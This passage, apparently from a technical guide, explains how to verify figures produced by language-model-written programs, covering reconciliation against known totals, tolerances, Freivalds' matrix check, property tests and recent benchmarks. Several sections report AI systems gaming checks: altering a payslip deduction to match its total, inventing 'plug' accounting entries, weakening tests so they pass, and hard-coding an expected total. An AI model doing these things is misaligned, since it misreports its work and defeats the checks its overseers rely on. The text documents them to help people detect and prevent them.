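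VerifiQuant's benefit is smaller with a stronger model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the prompted system gave a number on 22.1% of the altered questions, while VerifiQuant stayed at 10.4%. Almost all of the remaining difference came from questions that left a convention unspecified. Both models were old by November 2026, so the advantage over a current model may be even smaller.

A refusal is more useful when it identifies what is missing. For 26 of the altered questions, the researchers scripted a user who supplied the missing input or convention if the system asked for it. VerifiQuant then answered 73.1% correctly and the prompted system 69.2%, and neither gave a wrong number after the reply.

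### Beyond the library

The test design favoured VerifiQuant because the researchers built the contracts from the same 250 ordinary questions and their solutions, then derived the altered questions from those contracts. The system therefore had a suitable contract for every ordinary question and a matching bound for every out-of-bounds value.

When they rebuilt the library with only 50 formulas, 199 of the questions had no matching contract:

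| System | Correct | Silent wrong answer | No number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, with reference formulas | 95.0% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| VerifiQuant | 7.0% | 4.0% | 88.9% |

The program-writing model could already supply most of the missing formulas. VerifiQuant declined nearly every case but still gave almost as many wrong numbers as that model, because it sometimes used a similar contract that didn't fit.

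The researchers also had five people with financial training label 80 new queries without seeing any system's output. The panel decided that 46 of the queries should not receive a plain number. VerifiQuant gave a plain number for 4 of those 46, the prompted system for 6, the model calculating by itself for 10, and the system with only reference formulas for 26. The order matches the earlier test, but the difference between 4 and 6 could easily be chance.

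VerifiQuant's low count also results more from its small library than from its checks. It declined 28 of the 46 because it found no suitable contract. It requested the missing input for only 5 of the 20 queries that lacked one, compared with 16 for the prompted system. It also answered just 7 of the 34 queries that the panel considered answerable. Some of the others needed only a share or a difference, for which the library had no contract.

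Such a system suits a firm that repeats a known set of calculations and prefers no figure to a wrong one. For varied questions, the prompted system looks better on this evidence, since it answered 22 of the 34, all correctly.

### Wrong values inside the bounds

VerifiQuant checks the values the model copied from the question, but not whether the model took them from the right place. If the faulty opening price in the stock example had been $60 instead of $2.50, the reported gain would have been 175%. That is below the 200% limit, so the system would have accepted it, although the true gain was 10%.

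The same can happen with the broker's statement. If the software reads the quantity of position B as 450 instead of 400, the total becomes 183,377.50, which is 4.0% above last month's. Every price is positive, no value is missing, and the total is within the 10% limit.

A value can also be suspicious because it hasn't changed. In the opening chapter of the United Nations volume, Ferguson calls such values inliers. The US Department of Agriculture looks for them in reports from slaughterhouses. The number of hogs may barely change from week to week, but their total weight should vary, so an identical weight suggests that somebody copied last week's figure. Similarly, a price of 9.75 for position C two months running might mean that the broker hasn't updated it.

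Statistics Canada warns that edit rules can't detect small errors that recur in every period, and that tightening the rules doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the client's account also holds 2,000.00 in cash, which the program never counts. Both months' totals are then 2,000.00 too low, and the program calculates a rise of 2.4% when the true rise is 2.3%.

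## Reconciling results with values known to be true

When the software misread position B as 450 units, the portfolio came to 183,377.50, which was within the bounds. Comparing this with the broker's printed total of 180,467.50 reveals the mistake. The difference is 2,910.00, exactly 50 times the price of B, so the client knows to check that position.

The printed total is a known-true value, meaning a figure that somebody established independently of the program. Reconciliation can use several kinds:

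| Kind | Example | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Printed total | The broker's 180,467.50 | Whether the broker's own figures are right |
| Accounting identity | Assets equal liabilities plus equity | Errors that cancel each other |
| Audited past result | Last December's valuation, which an accountant approved | Anything new since December, such as the client's first bond |
| Exact solution | On an interest date, a 5% bond that yields 5% is worth its face value | Cases that have no exact solution |

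Users can check results against printed totals and identities on every run. They mostly use audited results and exact solutions to test a program before relying on it. For example, an engineer whose program calculates how an irregular bracket bends can first run it on a plain beam and compare the result with the textbook formula.

### How close is close enough

Two correct figures often differ slightly because of rounding, so the usual test allows a small difference:

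|x − r| ≤ max(a, ρ|r|)

Here x is the program's result and r is the known true value. The absolute tolerance a is an amount in the same unit as r, such as one cent, and the relative tolerance ρ is a share of r, such as one part in a million. x may differ from r by up to the larger of the two. With these example settings, the statement's total may be off by 0.18, and the one-cent tolerance applies to values below 10,000.

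A tolerance should cover the differences that people can explain in advance. If a broker rounds every value to the cent, each line can be off by half a cent, so the total of forty lines can differ from an exact calculation by up to 0.20. A wider tolerance only makes room for errors. A relative tolerance of 0.1% would let the client's total be wrong by 180.47, so the check could miss the omission of a small position.

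A relative tolerance alone doesn't work when the correct value is zero. Suppose two large sums should cancel, but floating-point rounding leaves 0.00000000003. Any percentage of zero is zero, so the test rejects a result that is correct for practical purposes. An absolute tolerance solves this, but when the correct value is tiny, it can accept a result that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

NumPy's comparison function `np.allclose` has a default absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which it adds to the relative tolerance. If the true current in a sensor is 2 × 10⁻¹² amperes and a program returns 2 × 10⁻⁹, the result passes. Zero would also pass, as would a current of the right size in the wrong direction.

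Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, turned 74 correct solutions to scientific programming problems into small reports and planted one fault in a copy of each. Running the programs again and comparing their outputs with the reported values caught 70 of the 74 faults. The other four faults affected outputs so close to zero that the differences fell within the default absolute tolerance of `np.allclose`. Two of these outputs were floating-point zeros, where missing the fault hardly matters, but the test can also miss a fault in a small quantity that somebody needs.

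The engineer with the sensor could calculate in picoamperes, where the two currents are 2 and 2,000, or set the absolute tolerance well below the smallest value of interest. Python's `math.isclose` has a default absolute tolerance of zero, so programmers have to choose one themselves.

### Three mistakes in one statement

Suppose the client's program now also reads the value column. A total check can then compare the sum of the values with the printed total, which accountants call a control total when it is used this way. Row checks can compare each value with quantity times price.

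| Mistake | Total check | Row checks |
|---|---|---|
| Position C left out | Fails by 29,250.00 | Pass |
| Values of A and B swapped | Passes | Fail for A and B |
| Quantities, values and printed total all in thousands | Passes | Pass |

Leaving out C gives 151,217.50. The row checks still pass because the two remaining rows are correct. The gap equals the value of C, which makes the cause easy to find. A difference divisible by nine is another clue known to accountants, because transposing two neighbouring digits, as in reading 23,280 as 23,820, always produces one.

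Swapping A and B doesn't change the sum, so the check on the total passes. But 1,250 units at 102.35 are worth 127,937.50, and the program recorded 23,280.00 for them.

In the last case, the statement lists units and values in thousands, with 1.25 units of A valued at 127.9375, and the program overlooks the note explaining this. In each row, units times price still equals value, and the values add up to the printed total of 180.4675. (If only the values and the total were in thousands, the row checks would fail.) To notice that the portfolio is a thousand times too small, the client needs a figure from outside the file, such as a record of having bought 1,250 units of A.

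### Which errors the checks miss

Many checks are linear equations, which only multiply figures by constants and add them up. One can work out exactly which errors these checks miss.

Write the correct figures as a vector x and each check as one row of a matrix M, so that Mx = b, where b contains the known-true values. If the program returns x + e, where e contains its errors, the checks compare M(x + e) with b. The difference is Me, so the program passes every check whenever

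Me = 0.

In the statement, e has three entries, which are the errors in the values of A, B and C. The check against the printed total adds the row (1, 1, 1) to the matrix, so it misses any errors that add up to zero. Swapping the values of A and B produces such errors, with e = (−104,657.50, 104,657.50, 0). If the quantity and price of A are right, the row check for A adds the row (1, 0, 0). The two checks together then catch any error in A and miss only errors that move an amount between B and C. A row check for B catches those as well.

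With n figures and k independent checks, the undetectable errors form a space of n − k dimensions, meaning that n − k of the errors can take any value as long as the rest offset them. A check that follows from the others doesn't reduce this number. For example, if A, B and C add up to the total, and the total, A and B all agree, then C must agree too. A forty-line statement with only a printed total leaves 39 dimensions.

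If only one figure is wrong, any check that includes it will fail, and two unrelated errors rarely cancel to the cent. The errors that pass the checks usually have one cause that affects several figures at once, such as swapping two figures or booking an amount to the wrong account.

Wrong units are particularly hard to detect by checking identities. Many identities, such as assets minus liabilities minus equity equals zero, still hold when every figure is divided by a thousand, so no number of them can reveal a wrong scale. The printed total doesn't help either if the program reads it from the same file in the same wrong unit. To detect the error, at least one equation must include a number from another source.

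### One account at a time

A simulated economy shows why a correct total isn't enough. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) let 100 language-model agents earn wages, run businesses and buy food in a model of a Nepalese town. They recorded the economy's state at 41,328 points across 91 runs, and the recorded total of money exactly equalled the sum of the agents' balances at every point.

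Adding up all the balances is the same as multiplying them by the row (1, 1, …, 1), so the total doesn't reveal errors that cancel. If the software credits a wage of 500 to the wrong agent, one balance is 500 too low and another 500 too high, but the total stays the same. The researchers therefore also reconcile each agent separately. The change in an agent's cash and bank balance must equal the sum of that agent's recorded transactions, counting receipts as positive and payments as negative. A second program, written in a different programming language, recalculates this from the exported data. This check can also detect an export that has lost part of the transaction history, which wouldn't affect the total of the balances.

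Every agent's account reconciled in all 91 runs. The study therefore shows that exact reconciliation of every account is feasible, but not how many errors it catches in practice. Reconciliation would also miss the misdirected wage if the same wrong agent appeared in the transaction record.

The second program runs 19 checks, and 17 of them passed in every run. One of the other two compared two counts of the tokens that the models had used. It failed in all 18 runs with one particular model because only one count included malformed replies. The other compared a measure of inequality with a snapshot that a later run could have changed, and the values differed slightly in 63 runs. Neither discrepancy affected the paper's results, but the researchers could only know that after finding the cause, which is why reconciliation includes explaining differences.

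The client can reconcile holdings in the same way. For each position, last month's units plus purchases minus sales should equal this month's units. If the purchases and sales come from the client's own records, this check would also expose the statement reported in thousands.

### A statement reader in use

Pawlak and colleagues describe a system that does for a wealth manager roughly what the client's program does here. The wealth manager receives statements from many banks, each with its own layout. An administrator loads one sample from a bank, and a model writes a program to extract the accounts and positions. The administrator points out mistakes in plain language, and the model corrects the program. A difficult statement usually takes two to four such requests. The saved program then processes every later statement with that layout without using the model.

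Several instructions to the model are meant to prevent errors before reconciliation has to catch them. The program must first look for the expected headings and stop with an error if they are missing. Counting a subtotal as a position would include some holdings twice, so the program must also identify positions by features such as a security's identification number. It must not rely on words like "total", because a client may own shares in TotalEnergies.

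The system then applies both checks from the worked example. Software flags any position whose value differs from quantity times price. Before anything enters the portfolio, a person compares the sum of the positions in each account with the total printed on the statement. Pawlak and colleagues haven't yet measured how many errors these checks catch or miss.

Their sample statement also uses the continental number format, with a price of 102,35 and a value of 127 937,50, which programs like the client's could misread. If a program strips out the spaces and commas, every price, every value and the printed total become a hundred times too large, while the quantities stay the same. Quantity times price still equals value in each row, and the values still add up to the total. For the invented statement, the program would return 18,046,750 and pass both checks. Pawlak and colleagues avoid this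 by supplying functions that can read both formats, so the model doesn't have to write that code.

### Planted errors in company accounts

Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, measured how many errors a fixed list of identities detects in real accounts. Panda took the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements from the annual reports of 43 large American companies. Panda kept one clean version per company and made 1,942 faulty versions by changing a single figure in each, mostly by 0.5% to 20%. Some changes broke a sum within one statement, while others created a mismatch between statements or with the previous year's figures.

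A conventional program checked 15 identities with a tolerance of 0.01%. It detected 52.8% of the errors overall, including every mismatch between statements but only 31.0% of the broken sums and 14.2% of the mismatches with the previous year. It raised no false alarms because Panda had chosen only identities that hold exactly in the clean data.

At this tolerance, the size of an error made almost no difference. If a figure appears in one of the 15 identities, even a change of 0.5% breaks it. If it appears in none, it can change by any amount, because its column in the matrix M contains only zeros. Looser tolerances then lose errors that the identities do cover:

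| Tolerance | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 52.8% |
| 1% | 38.6% |
| 5% | 21.5% |
| 20% | 3.7% |

A failed identity doesn't show which of its figures is wrong. The program identified the faulty figure for 62.6% of the errors it detected.

With 30 checks, the program detected every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts, because the added checks weren't true identities. The data listed only some of the items that make up each total. For example, capital expenditure is only one part of a company's cash flow from investing, so a check that treated the two as equal could be off by more than 1,000%.

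Most language models made the same mistake. Panda gave 14 models a list of relationships to check and asked them to judge 43 clean and 62 faulty sets of accounts without using tools. Some of the results were:

| System | Faulty accounts detected | Clean accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program with 15 identities | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
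| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |

Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged everything, so their flags couldn't separate errors from correct figures. Their arithmetic doesn't seem to have been the problem. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the discrepancy was real but harmless. For Cisco, the model correctly added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged the sum because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The difference came from items the accounts didn't list. Panda concludes that a calculator wouldn't help, and acknowledges that the prompt probably contributed, because it listed some incomplete sums as if they had to match.

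Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is also partly an artefact of how Panda planted the errors. Changing 532 million by 0.5% gives 534.66 million, which stands out among figures in whole millions. After Panda rounded the planted errors like the other figures, the model detected 79.0% of them, still without a false alarm. That is a good result, but with only 43 clean examples, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%. The newer models Panda tested from the same company did much worse on clean accounts, so a firm would have to repeat such a test whenever it changes models.

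Running code helps more when the calculation is the hard part. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in recent scientific papers, such as a number in the abstract that didn't match the main text, or percentages that added up to more than 100%. In astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 detected 79.1% of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91.1% when it could write and run its own checks. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true advantage may be smaller. In machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 also reached 91.1% without tools.

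### Checks that cost less than the calculation

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer in advance, but a proposed answer is easy to verify. For example, a program has to search for an investor's rate of return, but checking that rate takes a single step. Suppose a client invests 1,000.00 and receives 600.00 after one year and another 600.00 after two, and the program reports a return of 13.066% a year. Dividing the first payment by 1.13066 and the second by 1.13066² gives 530.66 and 469.34, which add up to the original 1,000.00. If the program had reported 13.66%, the sum would be only 992.34.

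For large calculations, this can save considerable computation. Suppose a bank wants to value 1,000 portfolios, drawn from 1,000 securities, under 1,000 price scenarios. The holdings form a matrix A with a row for each portfolio, and the prices form a matrix B with a column for each scenario. The product C = AB contains a million valuations, and computing it by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications.

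In the 1970s, the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check such a product:

1. Draw a vector r that contains a random 0 or 1 for each column of C.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives ABr without computing AB.
3. Multiply C by r and compare. If the two vectors differ, C is wrong.

Every step multiplies a matrix by a vector, which takes a million multiplications here, so one round takes three million.

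A small example shows how an error can escape. Take

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    claimed C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |                | 43  51 |
```

The last entry should be 50. With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the test exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the wrong product passes. Of the four possible vectors, the two with 1 as their second entry expose the error.

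In the university lecture notes *CSE525*, Alexandrova and Lei (2013) prove that a wrong product passes with probability at most one half. Let D = AB − C, and suppose that its entry in row i and column j isn't zero. Entry i of Dr is then that number times rⱼ, plus terms that depend only on the other random choices. Once those choices are fixed, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the sum, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. A correct product always passes if the arithmetic is exact.

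The probability that a wrong product passes k rounds of the check, each with a new random vector, is at most 1/2ᵏ. Twenty rounds reduce this to less than one in a million and take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number required to compute the full product.

With a vector of all ones, the test would compare row totals, which are control totals for each portfolio. It would miss errors that cancel within a row every time it was run. A random vector also misses some errors, but different ones in each round, and some possible vector would detect any given error. The vector has to be chosen after the program has produced C, so that the errors cannot be fitted to the test, either by accident or by design.

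Fixed tests can't easily replace this. Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* that fixed linear tests of an n × n product need at least n² equations, one for each entry, to exclude every possible error. The statement likewise needed three independent checks for its three values. Fewer equations are enough if only a few entries can be wrong, and Bennett and colleagues construct such tests from error-correcting codes.

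In *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, Mascagni, Ji and Li propose filling the random vector r with normally distributed numbers instead of zeros and ones. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product then has no chance of passing. With floating-point numbers, the comparison needs a tolerance to allow for rounding, so small errors can still pass.

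Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, turned this kind of test into a general concept, the program checker. They published the journal version six years later (Blum and Kannan, 1995). A checker receives a program and one input, and it has to meet two conditions:

- If the program is correct for all inputs, the checker accepts it with high probability.
- If the program's answer for this input is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability.

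Mori and Itoh explain in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers* that the checker may call the program itself, so it can also compare the program's answers for related inputs. Because the checker doesn't need to examine the code, the idea is attractive for generated programs, which may be long or different every time the model writes them. But a checker verifies only one answer at a time, so it has to run again for every new input. Even a perfect check of the matrix product wouldn't reveal that the bank had used last year's holdings.

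### Where the known-true value comes from

All these checks depend on a value that the program can't influence. A program that calculates its own reference value will always agree with it:

```python
expected = sum(values)                  # always matches
assert sum(values) == expected

expected = printed_total(statement)     # may not match
assert sum(values) == expected
```

A balance check is useless if the program calculated one of the figures from the others, and this mistake is harder to spot in a longer program. For companies that don't report total liabilities, Panda calculated them as assets minus equity. This is fine for a benchmark, because the errors are planted afterwards. If accounting software misread the assets and then calculated liabilities this way, the liabilities would also be wrong, but the balance sheet would still balance.

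Dong tested the problem on small reports, each accompanied by the program, a log of its run and a file of results. Conventional software traced every number in each report back to those files. It flagged all 49 faulty copies in which the files disagreed. In the other 25 faulty copies, Dong had written the same wrong number into the log, the results and the report, so the software found no disagreement and flagged none of them.

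Finding those faults required a new calculation, which can be done by running the program again, apart from the problem with values near zero. A language model that read the files also flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the result from the code. In one case it obtained 1 where the report stated 1,000. Two of the 23 flags were based on wrong calculations, and the model also objected to 12 of the 74 reports meant to be clean. Eight of those objections were correct, because Dong had made unintended mistakes in preparing the reports.

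Language models can also rely too heavily on a program's report that it succeeded. While an administrator was correcting a program that reads statements, Pawlak and colleagues showed the model a summary of the program's last run. If the summary marked the extraction as complete, the model tended to accept this even when the administrator had reported an error. The summary now lists what the program extracted without indicating whether it is correct.

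For the client, the safest arrangement is probably to type the printed total by hand, or have separate software read it, and store it where the program can't change it. Typing 180,467.50 would also expose the program that strips out commas, because its total of 18,046,750 would no longer match. The model shouldn't have access to the figure while it writes the program, because a program can produce a known total by an incorrect method.

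Even then, the printed total comes from the broker, so a match shows only that the program read and added up the statement correctly. If the broker forgot to update the price of C, the rows and the total would still agree. The client would need a price from the exchange to discover the error.

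## When a matching number comes from the wrong calculation

Suppose the broker's printed total is correct and the program returns exactly the same figure. The program can still be wrong, because a match can come about in three other ways:

- **Errors cancel.** A program overlooks a fee of 120.00 and a dividend of 120.00, so the cash balance comes out right.
- **A wrong method gives the right figure for this input.** At 5%, 1,000.00 grows to 1,050.00 in one year with either simple or compound interest. Over ten years, a program that uses simple interest returns 1,500.00 instead of 1,628.89.
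- **The model or the program makes the figure match.** For example, the program contains the expected total, or the model changes an input so that the sum agrees.

### How much a match is worth

If a share *c* of programs is correct before the comparison, and a wrong program matches with probability *q*, the share of matching programs that are correct is

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*).

If 80% of programs are correct and a wrong program matches one time in ten, 97.6% of the matching programs are correct. For a yes-or-no question, where a wrong program might match half the time, the share is 88.9%. If wrong programs always match, the share is still 80%, the same as before the comparison, so the client has learned nothing from it.

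A precise comparison makes a coincidental match unlikely. The 10% bound allowed totals between 158,670.00 and 193,930.00. Wrong totals spread evenly over that range would fall within 1% of the printed figure about one time in ten, but would match it to the cent only about one time in 3.5 million. A more precise comparison doesn't help with the other two causes. For example, a program that mishandles bonds will still match to the cent on every statement without bonds.

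### An audit of programs that got the right number

Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, measured how often a right number comes from a wrong calculation. They had 14 language models write programs with pandapower, a Python library that simulates electricity grids. A typical task was to disconnect a line, calculate how power then flows through the grid, and report the lowest voltage. Each of the 2,000 tasks had a reference program that gave the correct answer. A generated program passed if its figure was within about 1% of the reference figure. Whole numbers and yes-or-no answers had to match exactly.

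The researchers then checked whether programs that passed had done the required analysis. In one example, the task specified a DC power flow, a simplified calculation. The program tried to select it with a setting that pandapower ignores without raising an error, so pandapower ran the full AC calculation instead. The two methods can give similar figures. Other programs used the wrong network, left out a requested change or read the result from the wrong column.

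The rules for judging the programs allowed different code for the same calculation. They counted a program as wrong if it left out a requested change, even one that didn't affect the reported figure. This strictness makes sense if someone will run the program again on another grid.

One part of the audit compared two ways of working with the same model. In the baseline, the model wrote a program and saw only the error messages when it failed. In the full method, it also received relevant pages of the library's documentation and more specific help with repairs. The researchers drew 170 cases in which the same model had passed the same task both ways:

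| Which program did the requested analysis? | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 108 |
| Only the full method's | 41 |
| Only the baseline's | 4 |
| Neither | 17 |

The requested analysis therefore produced 87.6% of the full method's matches and 65.9% of the baseline's. The difference is 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.7 to 28.8). An ordinary accuracy test would have scored all 340 programs as correct.

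In the other part, the researchers examined 610 passing programs, 400 of them from the full method with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They sampled across model sizes and kinds of task, then weighted the results to reflect how often each group passed. They estimate that 18.5% of these models' matching results came from an analysis other than the one requested. That share fell from about 45% for the smallest models to 15% for the largest. None of the models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the share for those may well be lower.

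### Engineers, automatic checks and tighter tolerances

To find the wrong analyses, the researchers ran every program again with five automatic checks:

| Check | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Network | Whether the program loaded the right grid and made the requested changes |
| Solver | Which calculation ran, and whether it reached a solution |
| Physics | Whether the power supplied equals consumption plus losses, and voltages are plausible |
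| Extraction | Whether the program printed the right entry from the results |
| Origin | Whether the answer came from the simulation and changes when the grid changes |

The checks flagged 332 of the 610 programs. Two practising power-systems engineers judged each of these independently and agreed on 313. Where the engineers disagreed, the researchers reran the program if that could settle the question. The researchers also tried to refute every verdict that an analysis was wrong and dropped those they could refute, so their count of wrong analyses is more likely to be too low than too high. A review of the 278 unflagged programs found another 14 wrong analyses.

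After the researchers excluded 38 programs because of defects in their tasks, the checks caught 129 of the 143 wrong analyses, or 90%. But they also flagged 170 correct programs, so only 43% of the programs they flagged were wrong. The checks can help engineers decide what to review first, but engineers can't rely on them alone to reject programs. Several of the checks also compare the generated program with a reference program, and a firm that already has a correct program for a task has little reason to generate another.

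A tighter tolerance is simpler. When the researchers made it ten times stricter, about 40% of the open-weight models' wrong analyses that had passed no longer did, along with 1.7% of the right ones. The estimated share of wrong analyses among the matches fell from 18.5% to 12.0%. Tightening the tolerance is worthwhile if the known-true value is precise enough, but many wrong analyses still came within 0.1% of the correct figure.

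Failed comparisons were more informative than successful ones. The researchers examined 100 programs that ran but returned a figure that didn't match. In 89 cases the program was wrong, in eight the result was correct but in an unexpected form, and in three the task was ambiguous.

### Changing a number to fit the total

Shu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LAVA*, describe how a false match can arise in a financial document. LAVA is a system from the Canadian bank BMO for checking the documents in mortgage applications. In their example, a payslip lists five deductions and states a total of 7,633.44. The deductions actually add up to 100.00 more:

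1,427.28 + 4,683.88 + 344.28 + 660.50 + 617.50 = 7,733.44

The check should therefore report an error in the payslip. In the faulty output, the model changes 660.50 to 560.50, so the sum equals the stated total and the payslip passes. An interpreter can't prevent this, because the arithmetic is correct. It can prevent a related mistake that Shu and colleagues also describe, in which the model lists the right deductions but gives the wrong sum, 7,633.44.

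In LAVA, the model writes a formula and ordinary software calculates it. But the same prompt includes an instruction to copy the stated total, so the model has access to the figure that the formula should produce. Invented values or wrong formulas appeared in 3% of LAVA's answers for simple sums and 5% for calculations with extra conditions. For three simpler systems, the rates ranged from 5% to 30%. Shu and colleagues don't report how many of these errors produced a false match.

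Software can catch the changed deduction by checking whether every number in the formula appears on the payslip, since 560.50 doesn't. This check would miss a number copied from the wrong place. In another of their examples, the payslip has no start date for the pay period, and the model uses the payment date instead.

Models that keep accounts can also force a match. *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, published by Public Accountant, describes AccountingBench, a test by Penrose Labs in which models had to close the books of a real business. Penrose reported in 2025 that when a balance would not reconcile, some models made up transactions or used unrelated ones to get past the check. Such an entry, which an accountant would call a plug, makes the accounts balance but hides the cause of the discrepancy.

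Even without a plug, a reported total may not follow from the entries. According to PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation*, the balance sheets that models reported in the FinBalance benchmark differed significantly from those calculated from the models' own entries. Letting software calculate the balance sheet from the entries is therefore safer, as is having a person approve any entry that lacks a source document.

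### When every file contains the same wrong number

A false figure is harder to notice when the supporting files agree with it. A language model still caught most of the errors in Dong's 25 fabricated reports, where the results were wrong by 5% or by a factor of 1,000.

That result is only weak evidence that reading works as a general check, because the calculations were small and the model read each report four times. Dong also gave the model 110 faulty programs that another model had written and that had passed their visible tests. After eight readings of each, it had flagged 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. A fresh run from the original inputs is better evidence, provided the inputs are genuine.

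### Withholding the known-true value

Keeping the known-true total from the model takes some care, because it is printed on the broker's statement itself. The client has to remove it from the sample that the model sees, and also from the text that the program reads. Otherwise the program could do this:

```python
def portfolio_value(statement):
    return printed_total(statement)
```

This program would reconcile to the cent every month, even if the broker's total were wrong.

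A model can correct some mistakes without being told the correct value. When a program in the power-system study returned a wrong figure, Wu and colleagues told the model that the result was wrong and gave it relevant documentation, but withheld the correct figure so it had no number to aim for. Across the ten open-weight models, this raised the share of correct figures slightly, from 47.0% to 49.2%.

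Telling the model only that its result is wrong still gives it a hint if it can try often enough. If a wrong program has a one-in-ten chance of matching, three independent attempts have a 27% chance of producing at least one match. Strict tolerances and a low limit on attempts reduce this risk. But even combined with withholding the expected value, they won't expose a program that calculates simple interest if it is tested on only a single year.

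### Keeping tests out of the model's hands

A model that can edit the tests may make them easier instead of fixing the program. A repair could change the first of these lines into the second:

```python
assert total == Decimal("180467.50")
assert abs(total - Decimal("180467.50")) < 2000
```

The new test accepts 179,467.50, the total with the dropped carry. Fischer and colleagues expect an agent that writes its own tests to weaken them until they pass, so their research assistant takes its tests from the specification or from a separate step. They don't measure how often agents weaken their tests. The auditing system that Dong studied takes a milder approach and flags any revision that deletes or skips a test.

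A model that can read the tests but not edit them can still write a program with a special case for the tested statement. Keeping some statements for a final test that the model never sees helps. But if the client returns each failure to the model for repair, the final test gradually becomes another visible one, so the client needs new statements after a few rounds.

### Running the program on changed inputs

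Another approach is a property check, which changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then tests for that effect. For example, doubling every quantity on the broker's statement should double the total, and reversing the order of the lines should leave it unchanged. Neither check requires the client to know the correct total.

The five wrong programs below all return 180,467.50 for the original statement. The last column shows their results when the statement also includes the bond from an earlier example. The bond has a face value of 10,000 and a price of 98.50, so it should raise the total by 9,850.00.

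| Wrong program | Double the quantities | Reverse the lines | Add the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a stored total | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Reads only the first three positions | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Always values the first line at 102.35 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Doesn't divide bond prices by 100 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Uses the statement's prices when the client wanted today's | Missed | Missed | Missed |

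The checks work well together because each targets a different mistake. But nobody can test for the bond until someone has thought of it. No check in the table catches the last program, because its calculation is consistent but isn't the one the client wanted.

The origin check in the power-system audit also alters the input, in this case the grid, and tests whether the printed number changes. Some quantities correctly stay the same, so Wu and colleagues had to exempt them. A changed number shows that the output depends on the grid, but not that the program used the right formula.

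### Stock splits and tomorrow's prices

*FIN-RSI* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) applies property checks to programs that decide which shares to hold. Two of the checks address mistakes that are easy to make with historical prices.

In June 2022, Amazon split its stock, replacing each share with 20 new ones, so the quoted price fell by 95% although shareholders had lost nothing. A program that follows price trends treated the drop as a real fall in value and bet against the stock for 25 trading days. It ran without an error and returned plausible positions. The mistake can be detected by running the program on both the quoted prices and prices adjusted for the split. The positions should be the same because both sets of prices describe the same investment.

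The second check looks for programs that use information from the future. In these tasks, a program must choose each day's position using prices no later than the previous day's close. The check changes the prices from some day *k* onwards, and the positions up to and including day *k* must stay the same. If the position on day *k* changes, the program used a price that wasn't yet available.

Ye and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters on six trading tasks. Without help from their library, the models produced 451 programs that ran, and 258 of these failed the timing check. A further check found that 208 took positions before they had enough price history.

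In a separate experiment, the researchers varied what a model learned after a failed attempt. A hidden comparison with a reference program then determined which of 360 attempts per group were correct:

| Feedback after a failed attempt | Correct attempts |
|---|---|
| No diagnosis | 12 |
| Names of the failed checks | 22 |
| Names and causes | 37 |

Specific feedback tripled the number of correct programs, but nine in ten attempts still failed. Giving the models a library of ready-made functions helped more. In the main experiment, the share of correct attempts rose from 9.7% to 29.2% when models could use the library and had help finding the right function. Among the larger models (14 billion parameters or more), the same support raised the share from 23.6% to 64.6%. So for a standard calculation, it seems better to have the model call a tested function than write a new one and search for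 the mistakes.

Ye and colleagues keep the reference comparison because a program can pass the property checks and still be wrong. A program that never buys or sells passes both the split check and the timing check, so they added an optional check that the program takes positions. A program that averages prices over 30 days instead of the specified 20 would probably pass that check too.

### A second program

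The client can also have someone write another program for the same task and compare the results. This works on new statements for which nobody knows the correct answer. If the results disagree, at least one program is wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence of a correct result when the programs are more independent.

Bhatnagar and Marla (2026), in *Arya Forge*, describe a check that wasn't independent at all. Their software produces financial examples for training language models, and it used to mark a result as independently verified after repeating the same calculation with the same code. Any consistent mistake would have passed. They replaced this with separately written code that uses different methods for some formulas. It finds the monthly payment on a loan by dividing the amount borrowed, *P*, by a sum over the *n* months:

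payment = *P* / ((1 + *i*)⁻¹ + (1 + *i*)⁻² + … + (1 + *i*)⁻ⁿ)

For a loan of 12,000.00 over twelve months at a monthly interest rate *i* of 1%, the payment is 1,066.19. The usual shortcut formula, *Pi* / (1 − (1 + *i*)⁻ⁿ), gives the same result. At a rate of zero, the shortcut divides by zero but the sum still works, so comparing the two could reveal a mistake in how a program handles that case.

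The new code agreed with all 15,000 numerical records, which covered twelve families of formulas. This is good evidence against an ordinary coding mistake in those calculations. But Bhatnagar and Marla point out that both versions rely on the same mathematical specifications and assumptions. If the specification sets payments at the end of each month but the contract sets them at the beginning, both programs will return 1,066.19 instead of the correct payment of 1,055.63.

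### Why independent authors make the same mistakes

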